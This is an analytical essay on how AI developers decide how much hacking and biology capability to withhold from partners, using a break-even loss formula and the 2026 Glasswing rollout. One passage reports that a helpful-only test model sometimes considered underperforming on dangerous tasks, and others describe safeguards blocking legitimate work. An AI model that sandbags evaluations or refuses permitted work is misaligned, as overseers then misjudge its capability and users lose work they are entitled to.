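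Fable 5.1 got the same permission in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wider margin because the model was better at hacking. A harmful request that the safeguards miss can do more damage with a stronger model, so the developer has a reason to accept more mistaken blocks.

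In most other work, the safeguards reduce performance only slightly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%, only 0.7 points below Mythos 5.2, whereas Opus 5.5 is more than 16 points below Mythos. Anthropic attributes Fable's gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But the test covers many fields, so a biologist would learn very little about Fable from the 0.7-point gap. For designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Anthropic reports only the Mythos score, 85.1%, because Fable's safeguards interfere.

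For a partner that only needs a login, safeguards therefore usually cost less in ordinary work than a weaker model does.

### Testing what is left

Before giving anyone the weakened model, a developer should test it as a determined user would. Ordinary benchmark runs tend to underestimate what the model can still do, because they give it a fixed set of tools and no human help. A thorough test would have six parts.

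**The test should match what the partner could lose.** If the partner has only a login, testers should attack the system with its safeguards in place. If the partner will hold the weights, testers should turn the safeguards off and also test a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that makes the model refuse. Anthropic did this for biology with Mythos 5. Even that version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on dangerous tasks, so testers should check the model's work as well as its scores. Anthropic judged that this had little effect on its conclusions.

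**Tests should use the strongest tools and a generous budget.** On ExploitBench, prompting Opus 5 to continue whenever it stopped early raised its average from 9.62 to 10.14. The AI Security Institute warned that its results would probably have been higher with a larger token limit. A thief who has the weights can choose how long to run the model, so a score from a short test is only a minimum estimate of what the thief could get from it.

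**Trials with experts** can show how much a skilled user adds, which a multiple-choice test would miss. In one of Anthropic's trials, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat every specialist pair, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six pairs are too few to estimate the effect precisely.

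The same holds for hacking with a weaker model. Anthropic had kept hacking practice out of Opus 5's training, and the model was well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits, but it was still strong enough to help experts breach OpenAI. Jungco (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* that researchers used Opus 5 to exploit a flaw in a forum and combine it with a weakness in OpenAI's login system, and that they reached internal OpenAI systems in under 72 hours.

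**The test should allow every kind of fine-tuning that the partner could do.** This means anything the service permits if the partner uses a fine-tuning service, and any fine-tuning at all if the partner has the weights. OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Eric Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes training gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold.

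Comparing the weakened model with the developer's best model shows how much the weakening achieved. If the weakened model is almost as good, the weakening has failed. Comparing it with models that anyone can download shows how much a leak would add. Wallace and colleagues found that their retrained model was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. If a weakened model is no better than a free one, there is little left to protect.

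The test needs repeating whenever the model's setup changes, even if its weights stay the same. New tools, a longer budget or a stronger fallback model can all raise residual capability.

Anthropic may skip its most demanding studies, such as trials with human experts, for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its overall assessment of risk. This makes sense if the level of protection is already based on the strong model, but it leaves a gap when partners get a weaker one. A weaker model usually has lighter protection and more users, and its developer is more likely to let its weights be kept outside the company. The expert trial and the retraining test are therefore the tests most worth running on such a model.

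## Calculating how much capability to withhold

Tests can measure how much weaker a model is, but whether a partner should get the weaker version depends on what the partner would gain from the stronger one, how likely the partner is to lose it, and how much harm a loss would do. A simple formula can combine these inputs. The dollar amounts and probabilities in the examples are invented to illustrate how the inputs interact, and they are not a guide to what a real partner should get.

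### The break-even chance of loss

Let B be the damage a partner prevents by using a model, H the harm that follows if the partner leaks or loses it, and *p* the chance of that happening. On average, the stronger version is worth B(strong) − *p* × H(strong), and the weaker one is worth B(weak) − *p* × H(weak). The developer should give the stronger version if it is worth more, which is true when:

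B(strong) − B(weak) > *p* × [H(strong) − H(weak)]

Dividing the extra benefit by the extra harm gives the break-even chance of loss. A partner that is less likely than this to lose the model should get the stronger version.

Suppose an allied cyber agency wants a copy of a model's weights on its own network. Such agencies can't take access for granted. After the US export order of June 2026, ENISA was cut off from Mythos while some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview version, as Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported. The invented figures for the agency cover the next 26 weeks:

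| Version | Damage the agency prevents | Harm if it loses the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | $40 million | $1,000 million |
| Weaker | $25 million | $400 million |

The stronger version prevents an extra $15 million of damage but would do an extra $600 million of harm if lost, so the two balance when the chance of loss is 2.5%. If the agency has a 1% chance of losing the weights, the extra expected harm is $6 million, which is less than the $15 million benefit, and the developer should give it the stronger version. At 5%, the extra expected harm is $30 million and the agency should get the weaker one.

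The developer could also refuse to hand over any weights. Sharing the weaker version is better than refusing as long as the chance of loss is below 25/400, or 6.25%, so it is the best choice when that chance is between 2.5% and 6.25%.

That middle range exists only because weakening the model removed a larger share of the harm (60%) than of the benefit (less than 40%). If the weaker version prevented only $16 million of damage, weakening would have removed 60% of the benefit too, and both break-even points would be 4%. The developer should then give the agency either the stronger version or nothing.

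Opus 5 might pass this test for a software company, since it is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. It is less likely to pass if the likely thief attacks small, poorly secured networks.

A thief may also try harder to steal the stronger version. If the agency has a 2% chance of losing the stronger version and a 1% chance of losing the weaker one, the expected harm is $20 million for the stronger version and $4 million for the weaker one. The $16 million difference exceeds the stronger version's extra benefit, so the agency should get the weaker version even though both chances are below 2.5%.

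The benefit is hard to estimate too. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. That shows a strong model can be very useful, but the formula depends on how many of those flaws a weaker model would have missed.

### Adding lead time

The example covers 26 weeks, the assumed time until thieves can get an equally capable model elsewhere. After that, the stolen one adds no further harm. Six months is plausible for hacking, since the AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones.

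Someone who steals the weights on the first day can use them for all 26 weeks. If the agency has only a login, and the developer cuts off the thief after two weeks, the thief gets one thirteenth of that time. If the harm is the same each week, the extra harm falls from $600 million to about $46 million, and the break-even chance rises from 2.5% to 32.5%.

This is too favourable to logins, because after losing access the thief can still exploit flaws found in those two weeks, until the owners of the affected systems install a fix. A thief who expects to be cut off will look for the most valuable flaws first. If this causes another $100 million of harm, the break-even chance for a login falls to about 10%. The developer may also need more than two weeks to cut off access, as the contractor leak of Mythos Preview showed.

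A shorter lead time reduces the benefit as well as the harm, since the partner could also get an equal model elsewhere sooner. Halving the lead time to 13 weeks halves the benefit of the stronger version. But the expected harm from a copy of the weights falls to about a quarter, because thieves have half as long to steal them and, on average, half as long to use them afterwards. With a login, a thief loses access after two weeks either way, so the expected harm only halves, as the benefit does. The lead time therefore matters much more when a developer is deciding whether to hand over weights.

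Some thieves could get a substitute for a withheld model sooner than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how quickly attackers and defenders would get one. In its baseline, which uses illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders about 1.43. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. In that case, withholding would delay defenders more than the attackers it was aimed at.

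Commey points out that this doesn't settle whether to release the model, because low-skilled criminals may have no other way to get the capability. If a state that already has a comparable model steals the weights, the theft might do little harm unless the state passes them on. If someone posts them online, any criminal gang that lacked such a model can get one.

Some developers already take competitors into account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes OpenAI's policy of reviewing the risk from other companies' models that have crossed OpenAI's capability thresholds. OpenAI recognises in the policy that its own safeguards could reduce the total risk by less if a competitor releases a model without comparable safeguards.

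However, if every developer assumes that another will release the same capability, all of them will have an excuse to release it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that researchers should ignore what others might release and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A developer can reasonably take into account models that thieves can already get, but it should be much more reluctant to do the same for a model that a competitor is still deciding whether to release.

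### Adding more partners

A developer with many partners should work out the chance that at least one of them loses the model. If each of *n* partners has the same independent chance *p*, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 0.5% chance per partner per year:

| Partners | Chance of at least one loss in a year | Added by one more partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.50 percentage points |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.48 |
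| 50 | 22% | 0.39 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.30 |
| 200 | 63% | 0.18 |

Each additional partner adds less risk than the one before. With 200 partners, the chance that at least one loses the model is already 63%, so the next partner's 0.5% chance of losing it matters only in the other 37% of cases.

This reasoning suits weights, because the first stolen copy does most of the damage. With logins, the developer can cancel the first stolen one and still be harmed by the second. It therefore makes more sense to count expected login losses, which rise in proportion to the number of partners. With 200 partners, the developer would expect to lose one login a year.

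Because each additional partner holding the weights adds less risk than the last, it can be better to give a group the stronger version even when each member alone should get the weaker one. Suppose the cyber agency has a 5% chance of losing the stronger version, which is high enough that it should get the weaker one. Giving the stronger version to 50 identical agencies would prevent an extra $750 million of damage. The chance of at least one loss would be 92%, so the extra expected harm would be about $554 million. With these figures, giving every agency the stronger version becomes the better choice at about 33 agencies.

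A developer should be wary of this result because it depends on the benefits adding up while the harm stops at one loss. The most useful partners usually come first, so the 50th prevents less damage than the first. A second theft can also do further harm if the second thief would not otherwise have got the model. A developer that considers partners one at a time can end up in the same position, because each new partner seems to add little risk to a list that is already long. The developer should compare the whole list with a shorter one.

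The table also assumes that partners lose the model independently, which is false if they share a contractor. If a contractor has access to the systems of all 50 partners and a 5% chance of being hacked, on top of each partner's own 0.5%, the chance of at least one loss rises only from 22% to 26%. But a single break-in at the contractor could expose all 50 partners, and the developer would then have to cancel every login while its most important defenders were trying to respond.

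If each partner's 0.5% risk instead comes from the contractor, the chance of any loss in a year is only 0.5%, but a loss affects every partner. A developer can't tell these cases apart by vetting partners separately, so it needs to ask each one which suppliers can reach the model. Commey's calculations leave out correlated break-ins and leaks by the defenders selected for early access, so a developer can't use them to answer this question either.

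### Whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing research that people could misuse helps attackers more than defenders. They were responding to the dispute over GPT-2, in which some researchers argued for openness by analogy with computer security, where researchers usually disclose software flaws so that people can fix them.

They found that the analogy with software flaws often fails because other weaknesses are much harder to repair. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. But in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Some viruses have no vaccine, so knowing how to make such a virus would help an attacker much more than a doctor.

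Giving a model to a partner differs from publishing research because attackers benefit only if the partner leaks or loses it. Most of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors still help a developer estimate the inputs:

| Factor | Input it informs |
|---|---|
| Whether attackers could get the capability another way | Lead time |
| Whether attackers have the skill and resources to use it | Harm of a loss |
| Whether the partner could get it another way, and has the staff to use it | Benefit to the partner |
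| Whether an effective defence exists | Benefit to the partner, and harm of a loss |
| How quickly a defence reaches everyone who needs it | Benefit to the partner, and how long a thief can use the flaws found |

None of these factors helps with *p*, which depends on the partner's security and not on the capability.

Attackers gain most from knowledge when they have enough skill to use it but not enough to discover it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". For stolen weights, the attacker in this zone is probably a criminal gang that can rent computers but can't train a frontier model. Estimates based only on the most capable states will leave out such gangs.

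Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, partly because AI can exploit human habits. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. A software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Their argument is weaker for a model that finds software flaws, because defenders can fix those weaknesses most easily. A cyber agency may therefore deserve a stronger model than an equally secure partner that works on viruses with no treatment.

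Defenders also have less time to get software fixes installed. Landolt and colleagues report that attackers can now turn a published fix into a working attack within hours, which used to take days or weeks. They model the contest between defender and attacker as a game. The defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or study the fix, and then exploit it.

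In this game, a better model helps the defender if the defender gets it first. If both sides get the same better model, the defender is no better off and can be worse off, because the attacker's route is still shorter. This pattern held across the range of inputs tested, but those inputs came from a panel of language models, and the defender in the game can see everything the attacker does.

If they are right, a loss also reduces the agency's own benefit. The stronger version prevents $40 million of damage while attackers don't have it, and less once they do. The developer should add the difference to the harm of a loss.

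How quickly a partner can put a model to use matters for the same reason. Commey gives an example in which a partner takes two years on average, while attackers need three months to get a substitute. The chance that the partner is protected before attackers get the substitute is 11% with a one-year head start, and a longer head start can't raise it above about 11%. Such a partner would benefit more from engineers than from a stronger model.

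### Commercial reasons for a weaker version

A seller may offer a weaker version simply to make more money. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) describes how manufacturers deliberately damage some of their products to charge different customers different prices.

*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) describes a Sharp DVD player that could play European discs. On the cheaper model, the remote control had a plastic cover that hid the necessary button, and owners discovered they could cut a hole in it. McAfee also sent packages to four places by FedEx's next-day and second-day services. One second-day package arrived a day early, but FedEx held the other three in Los Angeles for a day.

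Suppose a software company has six possible customers, and copies cost nothing to make:

| Customers | Value of the full version | Value of the damaged version |
|---|---|---|
| One security firm | $1,000 | $300 |
| Five hobbyists | $100 each | $90 each |

If the company sells only the full version, it earns the most by charging $1,000 and selling to the firm alone. If it also offers the damaged version for $80, it has to cut the full version's price to about $775, or the firm will buy the damaged one. It then earns about $775 from the firm and $400 from the hobbyists, or about $1,175 in total. The hobbyists get a product worth more to them than its price, and the firm pays less than before. Deneckere and McAfee found that damaging a product can leave everyone better off in this way.

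This works because the damage matters far less to the hobbyists than to the firm. McAfee shows that offering a damaged version would never raise the seller's profit if all customers valued it at the same fraction of the full version and both versions cost the same to make.

Fable could in theory be a damaged good. It has the same weights as Mythos, most customers barely notice the safeguards, and security firms badly want them removed. But several signs can separate price discrimination from a security reason:

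| Question | Price discrimination | Security reason | Fable and Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the full version cost more? | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Can anyone get it by paying? | Yes | No | No, users have to pass vetting |
| What does the weaker version lack? | Whatever the best-paying customers value | Whatever could do the most harm | Hacking and biology skills, which fit both |
| Does the restriction lose the developer sales? | No, it raises profit | Often | Probably some, since users complained about blocked work |

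Anthropic presumably did not weaken Fable in order to charge more for Mythos. The clearest sign is that it charged the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and cut both prices by 20% with version 5.2 in November (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

Quartz (2026) reported that the original Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5. Anthropic sold no public version of Mythos Preview at the time, so it was an expensive product rather than a deliberately weakened one. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a business commentary, accepted that Anthropic's cautious roll-out was justified.

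A developer may have commercial motives for withholding capability even when prices are equal. Fable's safeguards also block distillation, which protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. Commey adds that controlled access gives the developer subscription revenue, usage data and dependent customers even if it does nothing for security. A developer may therefore withhold more capability than is good for the public.

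The developer may also withhold too little if it weighs its revenue against only its own share of the harm. Suppose the agency would pay an extra $15 million for the stronger version, and the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the harm from a leak. Its break-even chance of a leak would be 25%, ten times the 2.5% calculated from everyone's harm. A developer should leave its revenue out of B, and an outside reviewer should ask to see the calculation without that revenue.

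### Objections to the formula

Nobody knows the real probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many potential harms from frontier AI have neither happened nor been meaningfully imagined, so analysts can't even list them all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty and to harms that nobody can quantify.

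These are good reasons to distrust a precise answer, but the developer only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the break-even chance. If experts' estimates of the agency's risk range from 0.1% to 1%, they can all still recommend the stronger version. If the estimates range from 1% to 10%, the formula doesn't settle whether to hand over the stronger weights. The developer could then send a team to inspect the agency, or offer a login instead of the weights, which has a break-even chance of about 10%.

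Very large harms are harder to account for. Suppose losing the stronger version's weights has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. That adds $1 billion to the extra harm and cuts the break-even chance from 2.5% to 0.9%. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 100, the break-even chance falls to 0.14%. Nobody can reliably tell these two cases apart, so the answer depends mainly on the least certain number in the calculation.

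The possibility of preventing a catastrophe can also justify giving a partner the stronger version. If that version reduces the chance of a $1 trillion attack by one in 10,000, its benefit rises by $100 million, which is more than the value of everything else the agency does with it. To avoid arguing about such numbers, a developer can use RAND's levels to set a fixed security requirement for models that could help cause a catastrophe, and apply the formula only to partners that meet it. The developer still has to judge how strict the requirement should be, but it can do so once, before any partner is pressing for an answer.

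Partners that are refused a stronger model may also look for one elsewhere, as countries that couldn't buy American drones found other suppliers. An agency that gets only a weaker model from Anthropic might apply to OpenAI for a stronger one. If it succeeds, the chance that it will lose a powerful model is much the same, except that the model is now OpenAI's. An ally might also start building its own model. It is unlikely to finish within 26 weeks, so a calculation for one model will miss the harm, which comes later, when lead times are shorter and the ally has less reason to accept the developer's conditions.

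The formula also ignores that a developer can hand over weights later but can never take them back. Suppose the agency's chance of loss is equally likely to be 1% or 4%. The average is 2.5%, the break-even point, so giving it the stronger weights now gains nothing on average. If a four-week inspection would reveal the true figure, waiting is better. The agency loses four weeks of extra benefit, worth about $2.3 million. If the risk turns out to be 1%, the remaining benefit exceeds the expected harm by at least $6.7 million. If it is 4%, the developer withholds the stronger weights and avoids an expected loss. Waiting is therefore worth about $3 million on average, before the cost of the inspection.

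This argument is much weaker for logins, which the developer can cancel. Delay can also do permanent damage, because the agency may fail to stop an attack during the four weeks. The developer could reduce that risk by giving the agency a login during the inspection.

### What survives wide changes in the inputs

Commey's results show the risk of relying on a single set of inputs. The model compares controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, and two kinds of immediate open release. Commey varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations. Controlled access was the best policy in 7.7% of combinations when the inputs varied over narrow ranges, and in 32.3% when they varied over wide ones. The difference shows how much an analyst's choice of ranges can affect the answer, though the percentages are not probabilities.

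The cyber agency's break-even chance is just as sensitive. The figures for a login include the lasting harm from flaws the thief has already found:

| Change | Break-even for a copy of the weights | Break-even for a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 10% |
| Three times the extra benefit | 7.5% | 31% |
| A third of the extra benefit | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| Ten times the extra harm | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| A tenth of the extra harm | 25% | Always worth giving |

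The break-even chance for a copy varies a hundredfold, so the formula can't show whether a real agency should have the strongest model's weights. A developer that announces a threshold of 2.5% is claiming to know more than it does.

The advantage of a login is more stable. Its break-even chance of theft is about four times that of a copy, whatever the size of the benefit or harm, because the developer can cut off the thief. That advantage disappears if the developer takes the whole lead time to notice the theft, or if thieves are four times as likely to steal a login as a copy. Otherwise, a developer that is unsure about a partner should offer the stronger model through a login before considering handing over any weights.

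If weakening a model removes a larger share of the benefit than of the harm, the weaker version is never the best choice, whatever the chance of loss, *p*. A developer can check this roughly by comparing the two versions on the partner's own work and on the attacks the developer fears most.

Better security at the partner also helps, whatever the inputs. Halving the chance of loss reduces the expected harm as much as halving the harm itself, and the partner keeps the full benefit of the model. If the agency can cut its chance of loss from 5% to 2% for less than $3 million, that is better than giving it the weaker version, even if the developer pays.

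## Deciding when to widen access

A partner that should get the weaker model today may deserve the stronger one in three months, because by then competitors will have caught up somewhat and the developer will know more about how well its safeguards work. Developers have tried two main ways of widening access gradually. OpenAI released larger and larger versions of a model to everyone in 2019, and Anthropic gave one class of model to more and more people in 2026.

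### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released the smallest version first because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email, or fill social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes this decision.

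| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The first announcement |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI gave four research groups access to its models. Some signed a non-commercial agreement and received a model, and others generated text through a secure interface. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after someone retrained the model. The Cornell work suggested that each increase in model size did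 less than the last to help the text pass as human, which made the largest model less worrying.

Other people could build GPT-2 too. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated it and planned to publish the result, but decided not to after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest one, partly to show that this was possible. OpenAI concluded that secrecy would no longer work because motivated people could replicate whatever it withheld.

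OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but they had little technical skill, and the talk had died down by mid-May. It had seen no significant steps towards misuse by the time it released the full model. This finding is reassuring mainly about amateurs, because forums reveal little about intelligence services or organised criminals, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

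Nine months was not a standard period. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that none existed, and that serious research on a model's social effects can take from weeks to years.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic widened access to Mythos-class models in five steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 12 launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, and over 40 other organisations | To give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models |
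| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | To cover power, water, healthcare and other sectors that the first group mostly lacked |
| 9 June | Everyone, through Fable 5 | New safeguards sent risky requests to a weaker model |
| 21 August | Business customers, through scans of their code | Users who receive only findings and patches can't easily steer the model towards an attack |
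| October | Vetted security teams, through three access tiers | To let more defenders use the models |

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, no company yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated this on 2 June and explained how the company had chosen the new partners. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

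A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It had said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and it launched the model without having made them precise. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

In August, Anthropic added a fund of $35 million in credits for groups that repair open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In October, it merged Project Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

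### What the head start bought

In the first month or so, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them high or critical. It is much less clear how many of the 10,000 the partners fixed. Mozilla made 271 repairs to Firefox, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products.

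Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's work on open-source software. Anthropic scans this software itself, reports flaws to the maintainers and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first totals for reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated them on 2 November.

| Anthropic's count | 22 May | 2 November |
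|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws since patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

The security company VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes. Its researcher Patrick Garrity went through Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings individually, and found only 217 marked "fixed". VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026) breaks down the other entries in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had reported 4,866 more flaws to maintainers and had yet to report 193. The rest were 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings Anthropic had withdrawn.

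Both counts of fixes come from Anthropic's data. KIberblick found that the 217 fixes in the ledger are among the 629 on the dashboard, so maintainers have probably patched about 400 flaws that the ledger still lists as reported or under some other status. VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between September and November relies on the same incomplete ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, which means the dashboard total rose by 208 over the same two months. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws, which gives it a reason to be harsh.

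Even so, the 629 patched flaws are only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported and less than 2% of the possible flaws it found. A patch also protects nobody until users install it, and Anthropic doesn't count installations.

### Why finding outran fixing

Claude can search a thousand projects for flaws, but people have to check each result, write a report, and design and test a fix. Anthropic pays six security firms to check the results. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 6,009 of them. Maintainers had received 1,862 findings through this route. That left up to 4,147 confirmed flaws unreported, although some were duplicates.

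Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without the independent check. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). This removes Anthropic's bottleneck by leaving the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. They rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine.

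Claude's severity ratings add to maintainers' work. Garrity found that among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A volunteer who relies on Claude's ratings will therefore treat many ordinary bugs as emergencies. In May, Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

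Meanwhile, other people find the same flaws. The ledger had two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. In response, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait before the company publishes the details of a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, because it no longer expects a flaw to stay secret for months. The new limit applies to flaws that Anthropic reports from January 2027. It should push slow companies to make repairs sooner. It will do less for a volunteer who already has too many reports, although Anthropic says it will include a patch where it can.

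Owners who repair their own code are much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, business customers used it with the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches Anthropic had counted by November. The flaws may have been less serious, and outsiders can't check the figure. But the comparison suggests that a weaker model used by people who can fix the code may do more good than a stronger one whose reports go to people who can't.

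### A few partners or many

OpenAI gave more people access from the start than Anthropic did. Trusted Access for Cyber was open to individuals and companies two months before Glasswing began, and OpenAI offered approved defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a series of models for security work. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's small group with OpenAI's preference for wide distribution and graduated safeguards, which OpenAI calls "controlled acceleration".

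The two companies have since become more alike. Anthropic now has its own tiers, and OpenAI held back Astra in August. Anthropic's totals don't show which approach works better, because they cover only Anthropic's programme.

A small group makes the most sense at first, when a few dozen well-chosen partners can cover a lot of the world's software. Having fewer partners also means fewer logins to lose, although outsiders still got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. While maintainers are overwhelmed, having more people scan the same open-source projects would mostly produce duplicate reports.

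But a group of 200 is a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic itself expects will need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's first partners were also mostly large American companies, though important software comes from other countries too. Ee and Kraprayoon add that restricted access makes it hard to verify a developer's claims about its model and delays benefits unrelated to hacking. Vetting more defenders reduces these problems, and becomes more urgent as attackers get closer to having the same abilities.

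Ee and Kraprayoon's main criticism is that neither company has a concrete plan for turning access into better defence at the organisations that need it most. Hospitals, water utilities and ports, for instance, can't compete with banks for security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time but helps little unless they get vaccinated before it ends.

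Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government-backed programme that would decide which organisations need help first, turn models into tools that suit them, and send engineers to install the tools. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on software that finds and patches flaws in hospital systems. One team is building a simulated hospital network to test repairs without endangering patients.

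Anthropic's August products answer part of this criticism, because a hospital can benefit from Mythos through a security product it already uses, but the hospital still needs somebody to install the patches. The open-source figures support Ee and Kraprayoon on this point, since Anthropic had no trouble finding flaws.

### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was short. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By late June, GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI could still monitor its users and cut them off, so attackers gain more when somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

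AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured that delay in July using 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, and "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model at the time was Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The table adds its successor, GLM-5.3.

| Closed model | Open-weight model | Test | Result | Delay |
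|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI's 70 short tasks | Similar | 4 months |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Similar | Just under 7 months |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | CyberGym, reproducing known flaws | 83.1% and 84.5% | 4 to 5 months |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Writing exploits, 410 attempts | 56 and 50 successes | Not quite equal after 4 to 5 months |

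The first row is the most reliable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2's hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. AISI considers the result of its simulated attack weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a longer delay of 6 to 10 months, so open-weight models were catching up faster. AISI warned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview.

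Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 18 weeks after Mythos Preview. It held back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then let anyone download them.

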